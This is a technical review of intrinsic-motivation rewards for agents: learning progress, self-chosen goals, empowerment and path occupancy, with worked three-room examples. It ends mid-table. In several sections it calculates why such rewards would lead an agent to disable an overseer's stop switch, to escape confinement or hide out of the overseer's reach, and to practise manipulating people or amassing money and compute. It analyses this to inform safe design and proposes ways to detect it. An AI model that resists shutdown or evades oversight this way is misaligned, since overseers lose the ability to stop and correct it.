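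An agent can get better at prediction without becoming more skilled. For example, once it discovers that a lever is welded in place, it can predict the lever very well but is no better at moving it. The play mat was also simple, with every toy back at rest before the next action. The researchers let the robot look only one step ahead to keep the results easy to interpret, so the experiment can't show whether a robot that planned further would protect its future learning.

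Oudeyer and colleagues call a situation that offers progress a "progress niche". It exists only for a particular learner at a particular time, and disappears as the learner masters it.

### Agents that choose their own goals

A robot that explores by trying out movements can waste a lot of time. It may learn ten ways to push a ball forward when learning to push it in ten directions would be more useful. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) give this example in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*. Their robots choose an outcome first and then look for movements that produce it, which is much easier when there are fewer kinds of outcome than kinds of movement. Their four-legged robot had 24 parameters to set for each movement, but its goals were only positions and orientations on the floor.

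The program scores each attempt by how close the robot came to the goal, with a perfect score for anything within a set tolerance. It divides the space of goals into regions, splits the recent attempts in each region into an older and a newer half, and compares the scores of the two halves. The size of the difference is the region's interest. The program typically picks 70% of goals from regions in proportion to their interest and 20% from anywhere in the space. For the other 10%, it chooses an interesting region and sets a goal close to the one on which the robot did worst.

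Baranes and Oudeyer tested this on a many-jointed arm, the four-legged robot and an arm holding a flexible fishing rod. The robots learned significantly more efficiently when they chose goals by progress than when they chose them at random. They also found out which goals they couldn't reach, which matters because an engineer often can't say in advance what a new body can reach.

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning. A simulated arm at a table with cubes could practise reaching, pushing, picking and placing, or stacking. A single neural network took the current goal as part of its input and learned to pursue all of them. In about a tenth of its attempts the agent tested itself, and it used the results to estimate its progress LP on each of the N kinds of goal. It then chose kind i with probability

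p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| / Σ|LP|

The small constant ε keeps the agent trying goals on which it is making no progress, because it may have become ready to learn them. With ε = 0.2 and one kind of goal for each of the three rooms, an agent improving only at the lever would practise it 87% of the time.

The simulated arm learned to reach, then to push, then to place a cube and then to stack. Partway through training, the researchers shifted the agent's perception of one cube, which ruined its ability to push that cube. Agents that chose goals by progress regained 95% of their earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, while agents that chose at random needed 78,000. Choosing by progress helped most when the researchers added goals that no agent could achieve, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their moving averages lag, so the agent keeps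 practising goals it has already mastered.

The researchers contrast their approach with work in which agents have to do what an engineer asks, and sum up its instruction as "do whatever you want, but be curious". The agent had less autonomy than this suggests, because it could only choose among kinds of goal that the researchers had written. It also earned no reward for choosing. The network takes a goal as input regardless of its source, so a person could have supplied every goal and the reward would have worked in the same way.

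Recent work has mostly changed how the signal is calculated. *tinyDSM* (2026) describes a very small robot whose motivation to practise a skill is the product of the skill's novelty, difficulty and recent progress. Because the factors multiply, the robot's motivation falls when it stops improving at a skill, even if the skill is still fairly new. *Subjective functions* (2025) argues against ignoring the direction of a change, because doing so can lead an agent to pursue goals that turn out worse than expected. It proposes that agents seek goals likely to turn out better than they predicted.

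Whether a drive fades can depend on such details. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), simulated zebrafish with a new progress-based drive kept alternating between activity and rest, as real zebrafish do. Those with the other drives tested, including random network distillation and an older measure of progress, settled into constant activity or complete passivity. So a designer can't assume that an agent will eventually come to rest just because its reward measures progress.

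### Success, improvement and reach

Researchers use "competence" to mean different things. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) defines it as achieving goals the agent sets for itself, while Baranes and Oudeyer's robots look for goals at which they are improving. An agent could also earn reward for the number of goals it can achieve, whether or not it pursues them. These rewards affect the agent differently once it has mastered a skill.

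Suppose the goal in the workshop is to move the lever, and the agent tries once per step. A goal counts as within reach when the agent succeeds on at least 80% of tries. The last column uses a discount factor of 0.99.

| Reward for | Before practice | During practice | After mastery | Lost in a permanent stop after mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.5 per try | Rises | 0.9 per try | 90 |
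| Improvement | 0 | 0.4 in total | 0 | 0 |
| Reach | 0 | 0, then 1 per step | 1 per step | 100 |

Only the reward for improvement fades. The reward for success grows as the agent gets better, so the agent has a growing reason to stay at the lever and keep anyone from stopping it. A reward for reach closely resembles empowerment because it rewards the agent for keeping its abilities even if it never uses them. A designer could make this reward fade by giving it only once for each new goal the agent becomes able to achieve.

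The reward for success also depends on where the designer sets zero. In *CURIOUS*, an agent receives 0 when it has achieved its goal and −1 when it hasn't. If training counts everything after a permanent stop as 0, a successful agent loses no reward by being stopped, and a failing one avoids further penalties. Adding 1 to every reward would still rank success above failure at each step, but would give the agent a reason to avoid the stop.

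Measuring the size of a change in competence but not its direction causes a different problem. Suppose an overseer locks the lever after the agent has mastered it. The agent's success rate drops from 0.9 to 0, the program registers a change of 0.9, and the agent starts practising the lever again. Baranes and Oudeyer want this behaviour, because a robot with a damaged leg should find out whether it can still walk. But their measure can't distinguish damage from a deliberate restriction, so the agent would put its effort into the ability that the overseer had taken away. Its interest would fade if the lock held, but the program would register another change of 0.9 if the agent found a way round it.

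*CURIOUS* limits this problem by using the size of the change in competence only to decide what to practise. The network learns from success at the chosen goal. If a designer used the size of the change as the reward, an agent that planned ahead could earn it repeatedly by spoiling its skills and relearning them. A reward that counted losses as negative would give the agent no net reward for this, since each loss would cancel the gain that followed.

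### What practice does to the lever

In the three-room world, an agent can improve its skill only in the workshop, so an agent rewarded for improvement goes there and earns 0.4 by raising its success rate from 50% to 90%.

The same practice gives it more control, and mutual information shows how much more. At each step the agent either tries to move the lever or leaves it alone. If it leaves the lever alone, the lever certainly stays where it is. If it tries, the lever moves with probability p. Someone who sees that the lever has moved knows that the agent tried, but someone who sees it in the same place can't be sure. Engineers call this arrangement a Z-channel. The most information that the agent's choice can carry about the result, which is its empowerment over one step, is

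C(p) = log₂(1 + p(1 − p)^((1 − p)/p))

For p = 0.5, this is log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits. For p = 0.9, it is log₂ 1.697, or about 0.76 bits. A lever that always worked would give 1 bit. Practice has therefore more than doubled the agent's empowerment at the lever, although empowerment was not part of the reward.

Progress is only a rough guide to the control gained. An agent that went from never moving the lever to moving it on 40% of tries would also earn 0.4, but its empowerment would rise by only 0.25 bits. If a practised agent slipped from 90% to 50%, the size of the change would again be 0.4, but its empowerment would fall by 0.44 bits.

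After practice, the agent keeps its 0.76 bits but gets no more reward for having them. It wouldn't give up any reward to stay near the lever, so it has no desire for control in the strict sense. It may still have an instrumental reason to keep the skill if it needs the lever to learn something else, as the simulated arm needed to reach before it could stack. And if the agent later takes on a goal that conflicts with what people want, the skill it has kept will make it more effective at pursuing that goal.

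### Where self-set goals can lead

An agent can earn rewards for progress on goals that hardly differ. If a program treats every angle of a robot's arm as a separate goal, the robot can learn to hold its arm at 41 degrees, then at 42, and collect a reward each time. Grouping similar goals into regions helps, because practice at one angle improves the others, so the whole region soon stops yielding progress. Belikov describes a similar failure in methods that reward an agent for behaviours a program can tell apart, where a robot might just wave its arms in different patterns.

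In such a case, the number of goals the agent has mastered would keep rising while its success at tasks someone else chose stayed flat. Colas and colleagues guarded against this by testing their agents on goals the experimenters set and keeping those tests out of training. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) also uses held-out goals, to find out whether the activities that language-model agents take up unprompted affect what they can do. Outside tests matter more if agents judge their own progress, as *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) recommends, because an agent that grades itself can give itself higher marks without becoming more skilled. The paper expects self-assessment to complement external measures.

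People are another source of learning progress, because their reactions to an agent are neither fixed nor random. Oudeyer and colleagues suggest that this may be why babies turn their attention to other people at two to four months. Parents make their own responses easier to predict by taking turns with the child and copying it. In *Discovering communication* (2006), Oudeyer and Kaplan explored the idea that children discover communication through play. They placed a robot driven by learning progress among objects, some of which could communicate. The same drive could lead a more capable agent to practise persuading, provoking or distracting people who never agreed to take part. People also adapt, so each change in their behaviour would give the agent something new to master.

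An agent practising its influence on people would keep starting conversations even when it had no use for the answers. It would favour people whose reactions it was just learning to influence and lose interest in those it could already influence reliably. To test for this, an experimenter could replace a person's replies with a recording that didn't depend on what the agent did. An agent that wanted information might go on listening, but one practising its influence would have nothing left to improve.

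The most serious risk arises when the agent can invent new kinds of goal. It could then choose to collect ten coins instead of stacking two cubes, and once it can do that reliably, it can try for twenty. Each larger sum is a new goal that it can earn rewards for getting better at, so its total reward no longer has a limit. Coins may also help it with its other goals. The robots and simulated arms couldn't invent such goals because their designers had fixed the kinds of goal in advance. Colas and colleagues regard that as a temporary aid and expect autonomous agents to construct their own. Some language-model agents already propose their own tasks, and a task written in words can be about money or computing power as easily as about cubes.

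This would show up early in a log of the agent's goals. A growing share of them would concern money, computing time or access, the target would rise after each success, and the agent would hold more than its other goals required. An experimenter could test whether it wanted the coins only as a means by making them useless for everything else. If the agent still set itself larger and larger sums, collecting would have become a goal in its own right. Taking away coins that it could easily replace would then help to show why it collected them. An agent driven by progress would have little reason to object, whereas one that valued having the coins would try to keep them.

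## Rewards for empowerment

An agent rewarded for empowerment is rewarded for having options, whether or not it uses them. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because owning one leaves them better prepared. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this preparedness in 2005. Their examples were the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status in its group and the money in a bank account, each of which gives its owner more options.

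### Actions as messages

In information theory, a channel is anything that carries a message from a sender to a receiver. Its capacity is the most information that the sender could get through it by choosing messages well. Klyubin and his co-workers treated the world as a channel with the agent at both ends, so that the agent sends by acting and receives by sensing what happens afterwards. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe this as measuring how much an agent can do and "perceive to be doing". For an agent that observes the whole state of its world, the empowerment of a state s is

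Emp(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the agent's next action, or its next n actions, and S′ is the state that follows. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. Those choices must not depend on anything else in the world, so any information about them in S′ must have come from the agent.

The mutual information splits into two parts:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

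The first part is the diversity of outcomes, which is large when different actions lead to many different states. The second is unpredictability, meaning the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who already knows the action. In the three-room world, counting only what the agent can change inside each room on its next step, the two parts come to:

| Where the agent is | Diversity (bits) | Unpredictability (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
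|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Observatory, dial unread | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Workshop, before practice | 0.722 | 0.400 | 0.322 |
| Workshop, after practice | 0.977 | 0.214 | 0.763 |

The hall has eight positions and the agent can reliably reach any of them, so its empowerment there is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In the observatory, the dial could show any of four settings, but knowing the agent's action doesn't narrow them down, so its empowerment there is zero. A television showing random pictures also gives the agent zero empowerment, for the same reason. An agent rewarded for empowerment is therefore not drawn to the noise that traps an agent rewarded for surprise.

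### Scoring a state and acting on the score

An agent driven by empowerment maximises once to score a state and again to choose its actions. To score the hall, the agent is treated as choosing each of the eight positions equally often, because that gives the most mutual information. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls these imagined choices a device for scoring the state. They aren't a prediction that the agent will move at random.

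The second kind of maximising produces the behaviour. Under the usual rule, which Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) describe in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, the agent compares the states it could move to and takes the action that leads to the one with the highest empowerment. It repeats this until every neighbouring state has lower empowerment. Once in the hall, it could stand still forever and keep receiving 3 bits per step, because the reward depends on the moves available to it, including the seven it never makes.

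This makes empowerment a poor substitute for curiosity. Salge and his co-authors note that an agent may know very little about its world and still have no reason to explore if its present state scores well. Ignorance can even keep it away from places worth visiting. If the agent hasn't learned what its actions do in a corridor, its model will treat their effects as unpredictable, and the corridor will get a low score until something makes the agent go there.

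The reward also doesn't help with tasks that end in a place with few options. For example, it would favor staying outside a cramped cupboard even when a robot has been sent to fetch a tool from inside. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani address this by scoring only ways of acting that earn at least a set amount of task reward on average. They find that committing to a goal can reduce an agent's empowerment.

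### Planning blind and reacting

The original definition of empowerment over several steps is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and makes no further observations until the end. In a closed-loop version, later actions can depend on what the agent observes along the way.

Suppose a light flashes red or green at random and goes out, and the agent then presses one of two buttons. After a red flash, the left button turns a lamp on and the right button turns it off. After a green flash, the buttons do the reverse. If the agent has to choose a button before the flash, either choice turns the lamp on half the time, so the agent has no influence over the lamp and its open-loop empowerment over it is 0. If the agent can wait for the flash before choosing, it can turn the lamp on or off as it likes, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

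Philippe Capdepuy showed in 2010 that feedback can raise empowerment, though Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most situations. Closed-loop empowerment, computed over everything that happens along the way, is never lower than open-loop empowerment because, as *Goal Revelation* explains, an agent that can react could always ignore what it sees and carry out a fixed plan. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats the closed-loop version as the better starting point because it is more general.

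Plain mutual information gives wrong answers once the agent can react. Belikov imagines a robot that watches a dealer turn up cards and waves left for red and right for black. The cards stay on the table, so anyone could work out the robot's waves from the pile, and the two share 1 bit per card. The robot has influenced nothing. Closed-loop definitions avoid this by using directed information, which adds up, step by step, what the actions so far reveal about each new observation beyond what earlier observations already revealed:

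I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁)

The robot copies each card only after seeing it, and its wave says nothing about the next card, so the sum is 0.

### Mirrors, echoes and unseen boxes

The original definition of empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its sensor readings, rather than the state of the world. The two measures agree when the agent can see everything, but they can differ sharply when it can't.

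If the designer adds a mirror to the observatory and gives the agent eight gestures, the agent sees eight different images depending on what it does. Its empowerment by the sensor definition is then 3 bits, the same as in the hall, though it still can't control the dial. An echo would have the same effect for an agent that can make eight sounds. If the designer counts only changes in the room, empowerment is 0 in both cases. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proposes a similar correction, which counts an agent's control over what it observes only where the agent exerts that control by changing the environment.

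Counting states instead of sensor readings wouldn't remove every echo. In another of Belikov's examples, two agents take turns sending each other messages from a fixed alphabet, and each always answers a given message in the same way. With eight messages, each agent can get 3 bits per exchange without either doing anything useful. The replies are real events in the world, so they would still count unless the designer also excluded messages.

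Empowerment also leaves out any influence that the agent's sensors can't detect. Klyubin and his co-workers showed this in 2005 by putting a box in the middle of a grid and computing five-step empowerment for every starting square. When the agent could push the box and see where it was, empowerment rose near the box, because routes ending on the same square could leave the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same on every square. When the box couldn't move, empowerment fell near it whether or not the agent could see it, because the box was an obstacle. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore has no reason to seek or avoid effects that it can't perceive.

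### Counting outcomes

In a world without randomness, each action has one outcome and the unpredictability is zero. Diversity is greatest when all the states the agent can reach are equally likely, so the empowerment is simply

Emp(s) = log₂ N

where N is the number of reachable states. A program can find N by trying every sequence of actions and counting the different results, but the number of sequences grows very fast. With twelve actions and fifteen steps, there are about 15 quadrillion.

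Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, instead drew 1,000 sequences at random and counted the different states they ended in. This underestimates N, because a small sample misses states that only a few sequences reach. The estimate therefore favours places the agent can reach by several routes, which are also harder for an accident to cut off.

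### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

If actions have random results, counting isn't enough, because two actions may lead to overlapping sets of outcomes. The standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It finds the best probabilities for the actions by repeated adjustment:

1. Give every action some probability above zero, for example by making them all equally likely.
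2. Compute how likely each outcome is overall under those probabilities.
3. For each action a, measure how much its own outcomes stand out from that overall mixture: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s)].
4. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Go back to the second step, and stop when the average of d(a), weighted by the action probabilities, no longer changes. That average is the empowerment.

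For the practised lever, the program starts with equal probabilities of trying to move it and leaving it alone. Leaving it alone always has the same result and gets d = 0.86, while trying fails one time in ten and gets d = 0.65. The average is 0.758 bits. The program then changes the probabilities to 54% for leaving it alone and 46% for trying, which raises the average to 0.763, already correct to three decimal places.

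The algorithm is much slower on real problems, because a program has to repeat these steps for every state it scores and each step covers every sequence of actions. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) says the algorithm requires too much computation for a robot to run it while moving.

Tiomkin and colleagues found a shortcut for calculating empowerment in machines that move continuously and can push only weakly. A small enough push changes the later state roughly in proportion to its size, so a program can calculate how sensitive the machine is in each direction. It then divides the available power among the most responsive directions, using a calculation engineers have long applied to radio channels. With this method, the agent balanced an inverted pendulum without being rewarded for balancing it. A weak agent has more influence near the upright position, because a slight push there decides where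 the pendulum goes next. The researchers limited the agent's power on purpose, because an agent strong enough to force the pendulum into any position would have had little reason to seek out a sensitive one.

### Guessing the action from its result

For camera images and large neural networks, researchers use a variational estimate, meaning that they train a second network to approximate a probability that nobody can compute exactly. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende introduced this approach to empowerment in 2015. In the simplest form, which Belikov derives, a network q looks at the states before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. The reward is

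r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability with which the agent's policy chose that action. The agent gets a high reward for actions that were hard to foresee but are easy to recognise afterwards. If it chooses among the hall's eight positions equally often and q always guesses right, the reward is 0 + 3 = 3 bits. If q gives the right action a probability of only one half, the reward is 2 bits.

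On average, this reward never exceeds the mutual information that the agent's behaviour produces, which in turn never exceeds the state's empowerment. The first gap comes from q's errors, which are likely to be largest in unfamiliar places, so an agent may stay where q has already been trained. The second comes from using the agent's actual behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour. An agent that stands still in the hall has 3 bits of empowerment by definition, but its estimated reward is 0 because its behaviour is fully predictable. An agent trained on the estimate therefore has to keep exercising its options to keep being rewarded.

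Single-step estimates can also miss the combined effect of several actions. In one of Belikov's examples, the agent makes two binary choices, and the result depends only on whether they differ. Neither choice alone gives any information about the result, so the one-step rewards add up to 0, even though the two choices together determine the result and carry 1 bit of information about it.

If actions are continuous and the world has no noise, the mutual information can be infinite. Even with some noise, an agent could raise its reward without limit by making ever larger movements, so designers have to restrict the range of its actions.

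Skill discovery extends the guessing game to whole stretches of behaviour. The agent draws a label u, called a skill, at the start and follows a policy that depends on it. A network then tries to identify the label from where the agent ends up:

I(U; S′ | s) ≥ E[ log₂ q(u | s, s′) − log₂ p(u | s) ]

Karol Gregor and colleagues developed a method of this kind in 2016. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which followed in 2018, keeps all the labels equally likely and rewards the agent at every step for being in a state from which the label can be inferred.

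This makes long sequences manageable, but the number of labels limits the score. An agent with four skills can score at most 2 bits in the hall, and one with eight skills can score at most 3 bits in any room, however large. The network also only has to tell the skills apart, so small differences can earn as much as large ones. These methods mostly teach an agent what it can do from where it starts, and don't by themselves send it to places where it could do more.

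### Mazes and block worlds

The first demonstration of empowerment, in 2005, used a maze of ten by ten squares. An agent could step in four directions or stay put, and a program counted the squares the agent could reach in five steps from each position. The scores ranged from 3.46 bits (11 squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares). Although the program looked only five steps ahead, squares with high scores also tended to have a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows how generally this relationship holds. It failed in the grid with the box whenever the box lay beyond the agent's horizon.

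Salge and colleagues (2014) let an agent rebuild its surroundings in a small world of blocks modelled on the game Minecraft. The agent could move, pick up one block at a time, put it down or destroy it. At every turn, it estimated how many locations it could reach in fifteen steps after each possible action, and took the action with the highest estimate. They gave the same rule to agents with three different bodies and let each act for 1,000 turns.

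An agent that could climb one block usually dug down and used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels. A flying agent, for which blocks were only obstacles, cleared them from the middle of the world. An agent that couldn't climb mostly left everything as it was, because it couldn't have got out of a hole. Its score still included the places it could have reached by digging, so it was rewarded for options it could have used only once.

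When the researchers put one kind of agent into a world that another had rebuilt, it usually had less empowerment there than in a world built by its own kind. The reward gave the builder no incentive to leave other agents room to act. In a wider review of agents sharing a world, Salge and colleagues describe cases where one agent can gain empowerment only by reducing another's, and others where all of them gain.

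In a second experiment, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of its world. Touching the lava would kill the agent, and its movements would then have no effect. The agent usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. It did this by choosing the best next state each time, without planning the whole sequence. A state's score depended on how many places the agent could reach from it within fifteen steps. Holding a block increased that number, and so did placing the block over the lava.

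The researchers then let lava spread across the world from the far corner. At first the agents barely reacted, because the lava cut off few of the places they could reach. As their options shrank, some built an island, some dug tunnels and some stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. These differences came from the random sampling. No one had programmed a fear of death or a penalty for dying.

These results show that the reward can produce self-protection and large changes to an environment, at least in tiny worlds. The agents had an exact model of how every block and lava flow would behave, which a machine in the real world would not have.

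### Agents that keep moving

Empowerment agents can be rather inactive once they have found a good place. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* that such agents tend to settle into fixed routines with little variety. They have an interest in the comparison because they argue for a rival theory, the one that Moreno-Bote and his co-workers favour. But the climbing agent in the block worlds behaved similarly. In a typical run, it improved its surroundings for about 700 turns and then mostly stayed at the top of its staircase.

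Their alternative, path occupancy, rewards an agent for actually taking a wide variety of actions and passing through a wide variety of states. The average reward at each step is

α H(A | s) + β H(S′ | s, a)

where α and β set the weight of each kind of variety. The second term is the same unpredictability that empowerment subtracts, and here it counts in the agent's favour. A path-occupying agent can therefore be drawn to noise. In a simulation with one room where every move had a random result, agents that valued unpredictability were either attracted to the room or kept away from it, depending on how much they valued the future.

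Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested agents in four connected rooms, each with food in a corner. Every step used up energy, and an agent without energy couldn't move. When each visit provided enough food, a path-occupying agent went everywhere, and it walked almost straight to the food when its energy was low. The researchers gave an agent rewarded for eating enough random behaviour to survive as well as the path-occupying agent, but it still stayed near one food source most of the time. An agent moving at random died before it had explored much. In another simulation, path-occupying agents played something like hide-and-seek with a predator.

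A path-occupying agent benefits from avoiding a predator because death would permanently leave it with only one thing to do. Empowerment agents avoid death for much the same reason, although the two rewards treat noise in opposite ways. In the hall, a path-occupying agent that chose all eight positions equally often would get 3 bits per step for the variety of its actions alone, and none once it stopped permanently.

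### Stopping the agent in the hall

Now let an overseer stop the agent in the hall half the time. While it is stopped, every action it might choose leads to the same next state. The number of reachable states is one, and log₂ 1 = 0. Nobody has to add a penalty for death or shutdown, because zero influence is what the formula measures as zero, and mutual information can't go any lower. The agent's average empowerment is

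½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 bits

Disabling the stop restores empowerment to 3 bits. The average is also 1.5 bits if the agent has to choose its move before it finds out whether the overseer will stop it, as long as it can see afterwards whether it was stopped. If it could see only its own position, being stopped would look the same as choosing to stay put, and the figure would be about 1.4 bits.

An agent seeking information has to look two steps ahead before it has a reason to disable a stop, whereas an empowerment agent needs to look only at the next state, because that state scores higher if the stop no longer works. It would disable the stop for the same reason that the agent in the block world picked up a block.

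Unlike information gain and learning progress, empowerment measures a level and not a change. The hall offers 3 bits on the first step and another 3 bits on the thousandth, because the agent can still reach eight positions. With a discount factor of 0.99, and leaving out the step it takes to disable the stop, the expected totals are:

| What the overseer does | Stop working | Stop disabled | Value of disabling |
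|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses the agent for one step, with a 1/2 chance each time | 150 bits | 300 bits | 150 bits |
| Stops the agent for good, with a 1/2 chance before each step | 3 bits | 300 bits | 297 bits |

In the observatory with ten dials, disabling a permanent stop was worth 18 bits at the start and nothing after the agent had read the last dial. In the hall, it stays worth 297 bits for as long as the agent is running. Pauses also matter more in the hall, because an agent rewarded only for reading the dials can read them after the pause, but one rewarded for empowerment never gets back the reward for the steps it spent switched off.

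The agent can act on this motive without touching the switch. If a cupboard out of the overseer's reach had only three positions, the agent's empowerment there would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. It has only 1.5 bits in the hall, so it would give up the hall's eight positions for the cupboard's three to get away from the overseer. This may not amount to seeking autonomy, since the agent would avoid a faulty power supply in exactly the same way.

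The calculation assumes that the agent's model includes the overseer and the switch, but none of the mazes or block worlds contained either. If an agent had never encountered a stop, its model might not include the possibility of one. It would then compute its empowerment as 3 bits and predict no gain from interfering.

### Horizons and what counts as a state

All these numbers depend on the horizon. With a one-step horizon, pausing the agent for a step reduces its empowerment to zero. With a two-step horizon, the same pause does not reduce it, because the agent can still reach any of the eight positions on the second step. An agent with a long horizon therefore has less reason to resist short interruptions that it knows will end, but a permanent stop reduces its empowerment to zero at any horizon.

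A longer horizon also changes which rooms the agent prefers. If it has time to walk from the observatory to any position in the hall, the observatory is also worth at least 3 bits. Salge and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which an agent in the ten-by-ten maze has a hundred steps and can reach every square from every other. Each square then has a score of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the reward no longer favours any of them. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do everything have no reason to prefer one situation to another. Shutting the agent down would still reduce its score to zero, so avoiding permanent shutdown could be the only thing the reward encouraged.

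The designer also chooses which features count as part of the state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the formula as a sensor that picks out the features the agent is to control. The agents in the block world built staircases partly because the researchers had counted only the agent's own location. If a designer counted only the workshop's lever, and the agent couldn't reach it from the hall within its horizon, the agent would have no empowerment in the hall and would lose none by being stopped there. If the designer instead added a lamp that the agent could switch in the same step as it moved, the number of possible outcomes in the hall would double to sixteen. The agent's empowerment there would be 4 bits, and it would gain 2 bits per step by disabling the overseer's stop, instead of 1.5.

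Counting too many differences as distinct outcomes can make the reward the same everywhere, so that it no longer guides the agent towards any particular place. Salge and colleagues point out that this happens if the agent senses a record of all its past actions, because every sequence of actions then produces a different result. An agent with eight actions and such a record would have 3 bits per action in both the observatory and the hall, and would lose them only when somebody stopped it from acting.

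## Whether keeping options open amounts to seeking autonomy

An empowerment reward gives an agent a reason to disable a stop switch, at least in a small world where the agent knows about the switch. A more general argument is that any agent rewarded for having options will want to direct itself. According to this argument, having more options gives an agent more control over what happens, and other people's commands take options away, so an agent that maximises its options will resist commands.

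In the hall, the agent can reach eight positions, so it has 3 bits of empowerment. If the overseer confines it to two of them, it has 1 bit. Escaping would raise its reward by 2 bits per step. Because the agent is rewarded for having options, it has a reason to escape even without a task to do elsewhere.

Jacob Cannell takes a similar view in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He expects agents that optimise their own empowerment to seek knowledge, wealth, immortality, social status and influence. In his view, an agent that optimises nothing else is the clearest case of a dangerous machine, one that neither loves nor hates people but "simply does not care". (He proposes having machines empower people instead.) He is right about the reward as written, because people affect it only by opening or closing the agent's options. But indifference alone doesn't make an agent resist anyone, since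 a chess program doesn't care about people either and doesn't resist being switched off.

An agent that actually pursued a reward for keeping options open would have a desire for control in the strict sense, because it would give up other things to keep options it never uses. Whether it would also seek autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's direction, depends on whether that direction reduces its options.

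### A proof about universal AI

Cannell's dangerous agent seeks options because someone designed it to. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that the ideal reinforcement learner maximises empowerment even if nobody designed it to, so its power-seeking can be intrinsic and not just a means to reward.

Their ideal learner is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable world, weighs each by how well it fits past experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and his colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces exhaustive planning with learning. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, written ζ, and uses this mixture to predict its own future actions.

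The derivation starts from empowerment as the mutual information between a sequence of actions and what follows. Computing it requires the probability p of the actions given their results. Hayashi and Takahashi replace p with an approximation q, as other variational methods do, and the estimate then falls short of the true value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two:

variational empowerment = empowerment − D(p ‖ q)

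Next, they identify q with the learned mixture ζ and p with the optimal policy π*. The shortfall becomes the difference between what the agent has learned to do and what it would be best to do, added up over the steps:

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D(π* ‖ ζ)

As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the shortfall disappears. Self-AIXI matches AIXI in the long run, and Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that AIXI maximises empowerment.

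The conclusion doesn't follow. When the shortfall disappears, the estimate becomes accurate, but the empowerment stays the same and the agent has no new reason to go where empowerment is high. Suppose an agent earns its task reward by standing in the observatory, where it has 0 bits of empowerment. Early in training, its mixture gives the best action a probability of one half, so the shortfall is 1 bit and its variational empowerment is −1 bit. Once it has learned the task, both are 0. Its variational empowerment has risen to the maximum for that room, but the agent is still in the observatory and not in the hall next door, where it would have 3 bits of empowerment.

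Treating p as a policy also causes a problem. The probability of an action given its result is inferred backward from that result. Someone who sees the agent arrive at position five of the hall can be certain which move it made. A policy gives the probability of a move before it is made, which is 1/8 for an agent moving at random in the hall. Hayashi and Takahashi use this forward probability where the backward one belongs, so the mutual information over a single step comes out as zero everywhere, including in the hall.

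The link to Self-AIXI also depends on a term that Hayashi and Takahashi added to the agent's decision rule, a penalty with weight λ for differences between ζ and π*. In the original rule, λ is zero. They describe λ as positive in most places and negative in one. With a positive λ, their rule would discourage actions that the optimal policy favours more strongly than the mixture does.

They also argue informally that if two regions offer the same short-term reward, an agent that cares only about external reward might be indifferent between them, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more control. But AIXI also plans for later rewards, so it would choose the region with more control, for instrumental reasons, whenever it expected that control to increase those rewards.

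Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments and describe their results as mainly conceptual. Power-seeking can be intrinsic when a designer adds an empowerment bonus to the reward, but their derivation doesn't show that an agent without one wants options for their own sake.

### Options as a means

An agent with an ordinary goal may still seek options because they are useful. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how useful a state is across many possible goals, and call the result POWER:

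POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, V*(s) is the value of state s to an agent that pursues R as well as possible, and E is the average over draws of R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state. The factor in front turns a sum over all future steps into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to any available position in one step and stay there. With n positions, its POWER is the expected value of the best of n random numbers, n/(n + 1):

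| Situation | Positions | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently stopped | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
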